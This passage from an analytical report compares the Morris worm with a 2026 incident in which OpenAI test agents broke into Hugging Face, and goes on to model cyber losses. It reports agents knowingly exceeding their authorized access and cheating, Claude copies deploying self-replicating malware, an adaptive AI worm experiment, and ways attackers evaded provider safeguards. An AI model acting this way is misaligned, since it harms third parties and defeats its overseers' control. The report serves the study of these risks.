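| First sign for victims | Computers slowed down within hours | A monitoring system flagged unusual activity |
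| Time until the source was known | About 3 days | 9 days after the first entry |
| Main harm | Lost staff and computer time | Stolen credentials, code and private data; lost staff time |
| Legal result | Conviction, probation and a fine | No charges when Schneier wrote in August |

Both events were experiments that got out of control and did less damage than they could have, which is the essay's most important comparison. They also drew attention in similar ways, which the essay does not mention. People noticed the worm because it copied itself too often, and OpenAI's agents overloaded a shared service on 4 July, which forced staff to investigate.

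In 1988 the slowdown led to the worm's removal, but in 2026 OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its tests, and the agents were inside Hugging Face within a week. OpenAI had learned too little from the first accident to prevent the much worse one that followed. The company blames this partly on poor communication. The staff who handled the outage in July were not those who had seen the agents' messages in May, and the leaders of the response did not understand what the messages meant. This counts against the claim that accidents make institutions safer, because OpenAI had the evidence and did not put it together.

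Another important difference is that the agents can adapt. Once the teams at MIT and Berkeley had translated the worm's code, they knew everything it could do. OpenAI closed the routes it had found in early July, but the agents found others within days. Even a full analysis of the July intrusion will not show what the next group of agents might try.

The essay is also wrong that the truth emerged weeks later in a conference talk. OpenAI named itself five days after Hugging Face's announcement, and the August talk added that agents had been using message boards since May. The error makes the exchange of information look slower than it was, but the essay's underlying complaint is fair. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it only because OpenAI investigated and chose to say so.

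Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the law they had used against Morris, since Morris's worm was also an experiment that escaped. He added that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A reader replied that intent would be harder to prove and that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. The Morris precedent supports the reader, because prosecutors had to show that Morris meant to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff meant their agents to stay contained. The agents' reasoning included statements that the access was unauthorized, but a court would probably not treat a program's reasoning as its owner's intent.

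### What Perrow meant by a normal accident

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow used the term "normal accident" for one in which several small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw, in a system whose parts affect one another too quickly for operators to step in. He called these properties interactive complexity and tight coupling. He did not mean that such accidents were frequent or acceptable. He distinguished them from accidents that start with the failure of one part and develop in a predictable way.

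Perrow also sorted technologies by what society should do about them. He would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because he thought their unavoidable risks outweighed any reasonable benefit. He would have restricted others, including genetic engineering and parts of marine shipping, and he would have kept technologies such as chemical plants and aircraft but made them safer. On this view, whether society should tolerate accidents like the July intrusion depends on how bad the worst one could be and whether something else could provide the same benefit. Perrow would also have asked who bears the risk, and Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test.

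The intrusion fits only part of Perrow's definition. Hundreds of agents passed discoveries to one another through a service meant for something else, which is a good example of unexpected interaction. The definition also requires a system too fast for people to intervene, but here staff had time. They received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, and traced it to the right test. They could have stopped it then. By Perrow's standards, their failure to do so looks more like an ordinary management failure.

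### Negligence or a warning about alignment

People who see the intrusion as negligence have strong evidence in OpenAI's own account. The company missed warnings, and it already had a system that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI used the same incident to improve its monitoring. Still, even a much weaker monitor might have helped, because the agents discussed what they were doing so openly.

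Marcus argues in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that only clear liability for the harm would make the industry slow down. Anderson's work on cash machines follows the same reasoning, since banks that had to pay for fraud prevented more of it. Hugging Face has not pressed the question of liability. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His statement does not rule out negligence, which does not require malice.

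Toner writes that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that even the best of them still do not know how to prevent one. If she is right, OpenAI was hardly negligent in failing to train agents that never misbehave. But not knowing how to make agents reliable is a reason to watch them more closely, so it does not excuse testing their hacking skills with the monitors off.

The other reading concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the intrusion "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and fears it might be the last one. The evidence for this reading is that agents acknowledged they were going beyond their task and carried on, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. OpenAI also traced part of the behavior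 to training, a cause that a firewall would not have removed. Cheating and unauthorized communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

The transcripts support only limited conclusions. The agents were working toward a better test score and showed no sign of a larger plan. The safeguards were off, many tasks were impossible, and the model had been trained to be unusually persistent, so a critic could say that OpenAI had created nearly ideal conditions for misbehavior. However, companies have commercial reasons to make agents persistent and let them work together, and users will often give them impossible tasks by accident.

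Both explanations can be true, since misaligned agents can attempt break-ins that negligent companies fail to stop. If the problem is mostly negligence, companies that isolate and monitor their agents properly should see few attempted break-ins, successful or not. If it is mostly misalignment, successful break-ins may become rare at those companies while monitoring keeps catching attempts. Outsiders could tell the difference only if companies also published the attempts they stopped.

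## How large past losses were and what they can forecast

The AI agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 have produced few monetary loss figures, so anyone forecasting their cost has to use figures from earlier technologies. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 events between 1998 and 2024 that each hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Their losses total about $356 billion, of which $293 billion (82%) came from events between 1998 and 2004. Healey's estimate of more than $250 billion for the worms of 1999 to 2004 also relies on Johansmeyer's work.

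| Event | Estimates considered | Estimate chosen | In 2025 dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SoBig, 2003 | $30 billion to $37.1 billion | $37 billion | $73 billion |
| MyDoom, 2004 | $4 billion to $38.5 billion | $38 billion | $72.8 billion |
| Klez, 2001 | $9 billion to $19.8 billion | $18.9 billion | $39.6 billion |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | $7.7 billion to $15 billion | $15 billion | $32.3 billion |
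| NotPetya, 2017 | $3 billion to $57 billion | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| Slammer, 2003 | $0.75 billion to $1.2 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $1 billion to $5.4 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| MOVEit, 2023 | $1 billion to $15.8 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

SoBig and MyDoom, two worms that spread by email, make up 41% of the total. Slammer, the fastest worm of the period, adds little to it.

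Johansmeyer admits that the data are poor. Ten of the 24 events have only one estimate or several copies of the same one, and many figures come from popular articles about the worst viruses in history. The figure for the Chernobyl virus of 1998 is "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". Blaster, one of the best-known worms of 2003, is missing from the list. The conversion to 2025 dollars appears to assume inflation of 3% a year, which is above the actual US rate and adds more than a tenth to the early losses.

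Johansmeyer concludes that large losses have fallen steeply since 2004, but the choice of estimates exaggerates the fall. Johansmeyer uses figures at or near the top of the range of estimates for SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and ILOVEYOU, and at or near the bottom for MOVEit and the CrowdStrike outage, because insurers lost little in those two. Using the opposite end of the range for all six would lower the average annual loss for 1998 to 2004 from $42 billion to $25 billion and raise the average since then from $3.2 billion to $4.1 billion. The fall would still be large, but sixfold instead of thirteenfold.

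### Where the early figures came from

The estimates for SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen (another 2003 worm) follow those of mi2g, a British security firm. These four estimates make up 57% of Johansmeyer's total.

*The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (Cashell, Jackson and colleagues, 2004), a Congressional Research Service report, examined how mi2g and its main rival, Computer Economics, estimated losses. Computer Economics collected reports from its clients and other organizations, applied standard costs for cleanup, lost work and lost sales, and scaled the result up to a worldwide figure. Mi2g gathered information from banks, insurers, public sources and hackers' online forums, then extrapolated from it with secret formulas. It also counted damage to reputation and falls in share prices. Both firms sold security services, and outsiders could not check their models.

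Computer Economics and mi2g both estimated that ILOVEYOU cost $8.75 billion. But for SoBig, mi2g estimated $30.91 billion and Computer Economics $1.10 billion. For Klez, their estimates were $14.89 billion and $0.75 billion, respectively. Johansmeyer's ranges leave out both of the lower figures. Using them would reduce the total for all 24 events by about $109 billion, or 31%.

As with the Morris worm, losses are hard to estimate largely because lost time is hard to value. Employers pay idle staff their usual wages, so lost productivity may not appear as an extra expense in any company's accounts. Customers who cannot buy something during an outage may buy it a few days later. An estimate that counts all of this as lost will be too high.

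Other errors make estimates too low. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about a break-in, because disclosing it can lead to lawsuits, drive away customers and attract more attackers. Their technical staff may also fear for their jobs. In a 2003 survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI, 75% of organizations said they had lost money, but only 47% could say how much. Cashell and colleagues concluded in 2004 that any overall figure was highly speculative. NIST (2020), the US standards agency, found that many people still questioned the validity of such estimates.

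### NotPetya

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, malware that spread through a compromised update to Ukrainian tax software. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not restore the data. It reached at least 65 countries, and companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck each lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The usual figure of $10 billion came from the White House. Researchers at Rand, a policy institute, gave a range of $3 billion to $57 billion, which Johansmeyer set aside as an outlier. Some losses are easier to verify, such as the loss of about $90 million reported by Nuance, a maker of speech software.

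Johansmeyer's *surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* ranks several early worms above NotPetya, which people often call the costliest cyberattack in history. If Computer Economics was right about SoBig and Klez, those two would fall below NotPetya, but ILOVEYOU would probably stay above it, even at the $8.75 billion on which Computer Economics and a second firm agreed.

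NotPetya also shows how much of the total loss can depend on a few attackers. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS2020 Xtreme* (2020), a study of the largest losses of the previous five years, attributes one in five of them, and 43% of all the money lost, to attackers with links to governments. Forecasting from such a record therefore partly means predicting what a few governments will do.

### Losses compared with the economy

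Johansmeyer's total averages about $13 billion a year, or roughly 0.01% of current world output. By comparison, natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024. The worst year on the list was 2003, when losses were $67 billion in 2003 dollars, about 0.17% of world output that year. Even if every estimate on the list were ten times too low, the annual average would be only about 0.1% of current world output. The estimates are poor, but that matters little for the claim that societies could afford the large attacks of the past.

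Cashell and colleagues made a similar comparison for the United States. Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994 each destroyed buildings and equipment worth a little over 1% of US annual output. They thought the blackout of August 2003 was a better guide to a large cyberattack, because it disabled equipment without destroying much. The blackout cost $6 billion to $10 billion, or about 0.1% of output. That cost depended on how large an area lost power and for how long. Power began to return the next morning, so an attack that kept systems down for weeks could cost far more.

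More recent data show that smaller losses have grown. Cyentia Institute's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses public records of incidents and losses from 2008 to 2024. It found that significant incidents increased by 650% over 15 years and that an organization's chance of having one in a given year nearly quadrupled. The median loss rose 15-fold, to $2.9 million, according to FIR Risk Advisory's summary, *150,000 Incidents Prove Time Is the Variable That Matters* (2025). Inflation explains very little of that rise, since US prices increased by less than half over the period. However, more laws now require victims to report breaches, so part of the increase in incidents may come from disclosure, as may also be true of CERT's counts.

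These findings are compatible with Johansmeyer's. Johansmeyer's total includes worms that disrupt thousands of companies at once, but not ransomware attacks on single companies. If attackers moved from such worms to single-company ransomware, there would be fewer catastrophes to count even as the typical company's risk rose.

### Odlyzko's case for muddling through

In his 2019 essay "Cybersecurity is not very important", excerpted in *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko recalls that security experts had promised for decades that enough effort would produce truly secure systems. They also warned that neglect would lead to a "digital Pearl Harbor". Neither happened. Engineers still cannot build secure complex systems, and companies mostly made do with minor patches, yet the world did remarkably well.

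Odlyzko's best evidence is that many organizations did not use simple protections that were available all along. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that these protections could have prevented most of the damaging attacks. He infers that security mattered less to those organizations than experts believed, because the problems they faced were ordinary crimes and mistakes. Much larger disasters, such as the 2008 financial crash and the Fukushima nuclear accident, had nothing to do with hackers.

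One weakness of this argument is that the cost of insecurity includes the money people spend on preventing it. Gartner put worldwide spending on information security at about $213 billion for 2025, about 16 times the average annual loss in Johansmeyer's list. Preparations for the year 2000, when old software might have misread the date, cost about $100 billion, according to Cashell and colleagues, and little then went wrong. A list of losses would leave out that spending. Low losses in a world that spends heavily on defense also do not show how high losses would be without it. But Odlyzko does not want to end this spending, and at 0.2% of world output it is still affordable, so the objection weakens the claim in his title more than it weakens his argument.

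Hidden losses are harder to dismiss. Much of the harm falls on people whose losses never appear in a company's accounts, such as customers who spend months dealing with identity theft or dissidents whose phones governments have hacked. Odlyzko partly answers this for privacy by arguing that companies erode it mostly by collecting data on purpose, so better security would not restore it. His argument does not cover the dissidents, because hacking, not data collection, took away their privacy.

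The evidence also suffers from survivorship bias. Companies that closed after an attack do not answer surveys about what it cost them, and people ask why there has been no digital Pearl Harbor only in countries that have not had one. As with the worst-case Windows worm, a few decades without a disaster are compatible with an annual chance of about 1%.

Odlyzko expects that there will "almost surely" be one or more digital Pearl Harbors, and says that people can affect only how often they happen and how bad they are. His argument is good evidence that the total cost has been bearable, but it doesn't show how bad the worst case could be.

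### What heavy tails do to averages

A common model of heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution:

P(loss above x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss counted, and α (alpha) determines how quickly large losses become rare. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If m is $1 million and α is 1.5, about 1 loss in 32 exceeds $10 million and 1 in 1,000 exceeds $100 million. If α is 0.7, the proportions are 1 in 5 and 1 in 25.

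The average loss is the sum of the contributions from each tenfold range of loss sizes. At α = 1.5, losses ten times as large are about 32 times as rare, so each range adds only about a third as much as the one before, and the sum converges to $3 million. At α = 0.7, losses ten times as large are only 5 times as rare, so each range adds twice as much as the one before, and the sum grows without limit. The average is infinite whenever α is 1 or less.

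Real losses cannot exceed everything people own, so the true mean is finite. But estimates of it depend heavily on the largest loss the forecaster considers possible. With α = 0.7, the estimated mean is about $35 million if the maximum is $10 billion and about $145 million if it is $1 trillion. Only about 1 loss in 650 would fall between those two maximums, so hundreds of past incidents might include none of the losses that affect the mean most.

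The largest loss also depends on the number of incidents. Among n losses, the largest is typically near the level that only 1 in n exceeds. Setting (m/x)^α equal to 1/n gives x = m × n^(1/α).

| Number of losses above $1 million | Typical largest loss, α = 1.5 | Typical largest loss, α = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $22 million | $720 million |
| 1,000 | $100 million | $19 billion |
| 10,000 | $464 million | $518 billion |

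Ten times as many incidents make the largest loss about 4.6 times as large at α = 1.5 and about 27 times as large at α = 0.7. The largest loss grows because there are more chances for an extreme one, even though no individual incident is more dangerous than before.

The same effect makes forecasts that assume a constant average loss too low when incidents increase. Suppose incidents rise from 2,000 to 10,000 a year. A forecaster who multiplies the new count by last year's average loss will expect total losses to rise fivefold. At α = 0.7, they typically rise tenfold, because the average loss also doubles.

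### Estimates of the tail

The review *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two earlier studies with α values between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses. For banks' losses from errors, fraud and system failures, α ranged from 0.7 to 1.2, depending on the line of business.

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated α at 0.7, give or take 0.1, from a database of 956 losses of personal data. They measured losses in identities, not dollars, and the formula fitted only incidents with more than about 70,000 identities. In one published model, the cost of a breach is proportional to the number of records raised to the power of 0.76. Under that model, an α of 0.7 for identities becomes 0.7 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.92, for dollars. With the margin of error, the range is about 0.8 to 1.05, so it is unclear from these data whether the mean loss in dollars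 is infinite.

Estimates for catastrophes that hit many companies at once are even less certain. According to *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), no academic study had properly estimated how likely the largest losses from them are. The paper uses insurance claims from smaller events with several victims, which it calls "kittens", and finds that a Pareto-type distribution is plausible. It extrapolates this distribution to losses of $100 billion or more, larger than any in Johansmeyer's list.

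### Whether data breaches got worse

Maillart and Sornette found that the number of incidents grew explosively from 2000 until July 2006 and then leveled off, while the distribution of sizes stayed the same throughout. They nevertheless concluded that privacy was bound to become less and less secure, because with α at 0.7 the total number of stolen identities grows more than in proportion to time, typically reaching 2.7 times as many when the period doubles.

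*Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) examined 2,253 US breaches over ten years and found no increase in size or frequency. The paper attributes the alarming headlines to heavy tails, since one huge breach can make a whole year look like the start of a trend. The breach sizes best fit a log-normal distribution, in which their logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution has a finite mean, but in the tail the researchers could not distinguish it from Maillart and Sornette's curve.

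Much of this disagreement is about interpretation. A stable process with a heavy tail produces the faster-than-linear growth that Maillart and Sornette found, without any change in how often breaches happen or how large they tend to be. Edwards and colleagues used the same heavy-tail property to argue that nothing had changed.

A later study, *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015), examined 619 breaches worldwide, each of more than 50,000 records. Their frequency was almost flat, but α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, which means that the largest breaches were getting larger. Edwards and colleagues had found no such increase among malicious US breaches of more than 500,000 records. The countries covered may explain part of the difference, since Wheatley and colleagues found growth in the number of large breaches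 only outside the United States.

Both groups also made forecasts. Wheatley and colleagues estimated that the largest possible breach was about 200 million records and would grow by half in five years. Edwards and colleagues gave a 16% chance of a malicious breach of at least 130 million records within three years of September 2015. In December 2016 Yahoo disclosed a theft of data from one billion accounts, and in October 2017 it raised the number to three billion. That was 15 times the estimated maximum. The theft had taken place in 2013, so someone had already broken the limit when the researchers calculated it. (It is a less exact test of the US forecast, which covered only sensitive information.)

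### The chance of a new record

A forecaster can avoid choosing a curve altogether. Suppose that n past events and k future events come independently from the same process. Each of the n + k events is then equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the largest is one of the future events is

k/(n + k)

If the process that produces losses has not changed, the next n events have an even chance of breaking the record set by the previous n. For Johansmeyer's 24 events, the chance of a new record is 1 in 25 for the next event, 20% over the next six and 50% over the next 24. Johansmeyer has suggested that anyone waiting for "the big one" has probably already missed it, but there is only an even chance that none of the next 24 events will be larger.

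Johansmeyer would reply that the process has changed for the better, which we can check with the same reasoning. The record loss dates from 2003, and ten of the 24 events came after 2004. If the process had not changed, the chance that none of those ten would set a new record would be 14/24, or 58%, so the lack of one is almost no evidence of improvement. The five costliest events all came before 2005, which is stronger evidence because it would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. But three of those five estimates depend on mi2g, so the pattern may partly reflect who made the estimates.

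The formula depends on the number of events rather than the number of years, which matters when a technology is spreading quickly. If the number of incidents doubles every year, each year has slightly more incidents than all earlier years combined. Each year therefore has a slightly better than even chance of setting a new record, even if incidents are no worse on average. Of the incidents CERT counted from 1988 through 2003, 43% came in 2003, so if the process behind them had not changed, there was a 43% chance that the largest would come that year.

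Estimating how far a new record might exceed the old one requires a curve. With the Pareto distribution and as many future events as past ones, the chance of a loss at least ten times the old record is about 1/(1 + 10^α), which is 3% at α = 1.5 and 17% at α = 0.7. Ten times the cost of SoBig would be $730 billion. That is within the range of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion that the insurance market Lloyd's of London published in 2015 for a hypothetical attack that blacks out the northeastern United States. Johansmeyer gives such scenarios little credit because they extrapolate so far from thin data. That criticism is fair, but the data are also too thin to rule the scenarios out.

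Even if AI agents were perfectly analogous to earlier technologies, the next loss could therefore exceed the worst past one. The analogy may also be imperfect. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) reports that both the frequency and severity of cyber losses have varied a good deal over time, even without AI agents. If agents change the pattern of losses again, k/(n + k) could be too low or too high, depending on what they change.

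## Where AI agents differ from earlier technologies

A forecast based on past losses assumes that future incidents will come from the same process that produced past ones. AI agents change that process. Some changes make a very large incident more likely, while others give defenders a kind of control they never had over worms or hijacked cameras.

### Software that chooses its own steps

Earlier malware could do more damage than its author intended, as the Morris worm did by copying itself too often, but it could not come up with a new kind of damage. An agent works out its own steps toward a goal, so the people who start it may not know what it will do.

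SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model competing goals for rewriting a shared program in another programming language. The job was ordinary software maintenance, but the copies attacked one another with self-replicating malware. Anthropic designed the test to mirror behavior it had already seen in real use.

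This difference raises the expected number of incidents, because a break-in can now happen without anyone intending it. It could make incidents more or less severe, since an agent can also hold back from causing damage. The agents inside Hugging Face's systems, for example, only simulated their destructive commands.

Security practitioners can reply that an agent can take only the actions its permissions allow, so restricting access works whatever the agent decides. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, and that extra money would do more good if spent on control than on training agents to behave better. But they do not think the problem is solved, because more capable agents will need better controls than exist now.

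### Attacks that adapt to each target

A traditional worm breaks into computers using a fixed set of methods, so patching the flaws it exploits stops it. An AI agent can try another method when one fails.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested a worm that used an open-weight model from 2025, which runs on a single high-end graphics chip. They released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated office computers, servers and connected devices. On average per run, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It also exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

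The paper reports that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 out of the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified.

Neither percentage is an estimate for a real company, because the researchers had put at least one exploitable flaw on every machine and no security software was detecting or blocking attacks. They also supplied computing power at the start, to represent machines the worm had already infected. The result does show that one program can get into many different kinds of system, which removes some of the protection that Geer and colleagues hoped to gain from a wider mix of software.

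The worm was slow, however. It spread from one machine to about 21 in seven days, so the number of infected machines doubled about every 38 hours on average. It probably grew faster at first, before the worm ran short of easy targets. At the average rate, it would need about 26 days to reach 75,000 machines, which Slammer did within minutes. Adaptation therefore lets a worm reach more machines but, for now, also slows it down, which gives defenders more time if they notice it. The worm in the study made no effort to hide, and a faster model would shorten the delay.

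Mitchell Spicer, a cofounder of the company Revelion AI, argues that speed may matter less than AI's potential to make finding weaknesses and new targets cheaper (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Worms*).

### Many copies of one model

Thousands of companies can run agents based on the same model, creating a monoculture in which the agents share behavioral tendencies as well as software.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have an agent with a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in a given year. If those chances are independent, about 10 companies will have an incident, and a year with more than 25 will be extremely rare. If all the risk instead comes from one shared weakness, there is a 99% chance that no company has an incident that year and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do at once. The expected number is 10 in both cases, but in the second the worst year is far worse, and an observer would measure an incident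 rate of zero in 99 years out of 100.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Most of the OpenAI agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, but some refused. The Claude copies in Anthropic's experiment fought each other, so agents running the same model will not necessarily cooperate.

Shared models make the worst case larger, but the provider of a hosted model can also repair every copy at once. This helps most when a weakness appears in a few places first, and comes too late to prevent the damage if the weakness appears everywhere at once.

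### Paying for computing power

A hijacked camera in a botnet costs the attacker almost nothing to run, but an AI agent needs a model, which needs computing power. In *The agents that could take over the internet — or not* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, says an attacker can either rent a hosted model, whose provider can cut off access, or run an open-weight model and pay for the computers. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

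Lee is right that this lowers the expected scale, but an attacker might steal the computing power, as the experimental worm did. Guan and colleagues conclude that each new infection then costs the attacker nothing. The worm's spread is instead limited by the number of machines it can reach that are powerful enough to run it. Companies own many powerful graphics chips, but home routers have nothing comparable.

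Weaker devices might be able to run an agent together. Mousicos describes research in which Anthropic spread a program across 15 Android TV boxes, using a little of each one's power. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, reports that four botnets that the United States, Germany and Canada acted against in March 2026 had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers. If 15 such devices could run one agent, three million could run 200,000. This calculation is optimistic for the attacker, because many cameras are less powerful than a TV box, and any model that fits on 15 such devices is likely to be much weaker than the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

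An attacker can also use AI to prepare an attack that runs without it. Healey cites Anthropic's finding that its Mythos Preview model turned known vulnerabilities into eight working attacks within a few hours, for well under $20,000. According to Sabin, researchers at the security firm Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could take over accounts on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and spread to the victims' contacts. Once built, such a worm can spread without a model, so if it cost $20,000 and infected as many computers as Code Red, the cost would be less than six cents per computer. The price of computing therefore limits agents that reason as they spread much more than it limits people who use agents to write ordinary malware.

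### Who can switch a model off

The provider of a hosted model can close an attacker's account, which nobody could do to the creator of the Slammer worm. This lowers the expected scale of attacks that depend on hosted models, but attackers can switch to other models. Sabin cites Anthropic's head of threat intelligence as saying that, in a number of cases, attackers moved to open-weight models after Claude's safeguards got in their way. The safeguards still help if the replacement is a weaker model, but the provider can no longer see what the attacker is doing.

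Attackers can also spread their requests among several providers. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a program that queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini before choosing its next action, and can keep running if it loses one of them. Suppose each provider has an independent 90% chance of noticing and blocking the malware, and any one model can keep it running. The chance of stopping it is then 0.9^4, or about 66%. Providers could improve these odds by warning one another.

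When an agent runs on an open-weight model, there may be no provider that can stop it. No AI company could have shut down the experimental worm, for example, because it carried its own model. Internet providers could still disconnect infected machines, as some probably did against Mirai, but they would have to find them first.

### Greater reliance on networks

When Slammer struck in 2003, Healey's investment bank could disconnect from the internet for a week. A bank that did so today would cut off customers who pay by phone and staff whose software runs in the cloud. The same outage does more harm now than in 2003, and much more than in 1988.

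Greater reliance on AI agents makes each failure more damaging, but not necessarily more common. Reliance on networks also grew enormously between 2004 and 2024, while large losses fell at least sixfold by Johansmeyer's estimates. The companies that people came to rely on had the money and the motive to protect themselves. The decline may also have depended on attackers preferring theft to disruption, so it is less reassuring about agents whose aims nobody chose.

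### Defenders with the same tools

Healey gives figures that suggest defenders are falling behind attackers. Five years ago, the first confirmed attack using a vulnerability came ten months after the vulnerability was disclosed. It now comes after three hours, while organizations take an average of 243 days to install a patch. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the average organization used to finish patching about two months before the first attack and now remains exposed for nearly eight months after it.

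Comparing the time to first attack with the average patching time is too simple. The first attack reaches one victim, and most organizations are attacked later or never. Average patching time may include minor flaws and forgotten machines, so it is a poor guide to how fast a hospital fixes an urgent problem. The ten-month starting point also depends heavily on which vulnerabilities are included in the average. In 2001, for example, the first worm to use the Code Red flaw appeared 24 days after the flaw was disclosed.

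The direction of the change is more certain than its size. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) argues that defenders can no longer assume they will have time to patch. It mentions researchers who quickly and easily reproduced hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information. Even an organization that patched ten times as fast as Healey's average would take about 24 days, almost 200 times as long as three hours. Better traditional patching cannot close that gap, but automatic updates might, or defenses that limit the damage before a patch exists.

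Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. In a US government competition in August 2025, seven teams' AI systems found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing time. Schneier, Adkins and Evron imagine software companies repairing flaws automatically before release and, later, customers patching other companies' software without waiting for permission. They call these ideas speculation and note that customers' patches would raise questions about correctness and liability. A faulty patch can also do widespread damage, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did.

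*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, while defenders can watch their own networks and outnumber the attackers. Lohn considered how AI might change each argument and found no single answer to which side it would help. The question is still open. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that agents could plausibly upset the balance, and that the evidence, though not conclusive, already justified urgent action.

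The benefits will also be uneven. Healey expects many countries to depend on American or Chinese companies for AI-based defense, and politics could interrupt the supply. The US government briefly shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in 2026, which would have cut off anyone relying on them for protection. Shutting down a model to stop an attacker can also take it away from defenders.

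### Amodei's forecast and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could become able to take over "the entire internet" by building a botnet that people could not easily remove. The swarm he has in mind would be as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face but more capable, and the damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay describes what a swarm might be able to do, although people often repeat it as a prediction that one will do it.

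Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that even agents would find it nearly impossible and very expensive to take over the whole internet, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. The internet consists of many separate networks and technologies. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and said such forecasts leave out the steps between concept and reality. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, however, thought swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers.

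In the forecast, Amodei assumes that capabilities will improve much faster than control over agents, because AI has begun to speed up its own development. Amodei also assumes that a swarm could find enough computing power and keep it while people tried to remove the swarm. This assumption is weaker. OpenAI was running its agents, so they had no computing bill to pay, but OpenAI could also turn them off. To persist, a swarm would have to move elsewhere and either take a large model with it or rely on a smaller one.

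The critics assume that the internet's variety protects it and that attackers must pay for computing. The experimental worm is evidence against both assumptions, though it was tested on only 33 deliberately vulnerable machines. The critics' objection to the phrase "entire internet" is stronger, because four large botnets together had only three million of the billions of connected devices.

Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would require much less than the entire internet. The CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1% of Windows computers and cost the largest US companies about $5.4 billion. A loss of $200 billion would be about 37 times as large, which a longer outage or a few failures at major suppliers might cause. Past losses still make such an event look unlikely in any one year. It would cost about 2.7 times as much as SoBig, the record among the 24 events in Johansmeyer's list,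 which covers 27 years. With a heavy-tailed (Pareto) curve, the chance that the next event would be that costly is

1/(1 + 24 × 2.7^α)

or about 1% to 2% for α between 1.5 and 0.7. Anyone who thinks such a loss is likely within a year must therefore believe that agents have already changed the process behind the losses, or soon will.

No such botnet appears to have been reported by early December 2026. That is almost no evidence against the forecast, which covers March to September 2027. According to Mousicos, Anthropic described AI worms in October as "months away", which fits the forecast but comes from the same company. Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, which Deutscher (2026) covered in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*.

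### Whether small failures come before large ones

Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents of 2026 support what they call the continuity hypothesis, which implies that dangerous behavior will become visible before it can do serious harm. They credit the AI safety community with keeping pressure on companies once the behavior became known.

They say they underestimated AI's hacking skills partly because they underplayed how uneven its abilities are. This concession is significant because progress can look gradual on average while one dangerous skill improves quickly. Amodei agrees with them that the Hugging Face intrusion did minimal economic damage. Their main disagreement is about how much time remains before a similar failure does much more damage.

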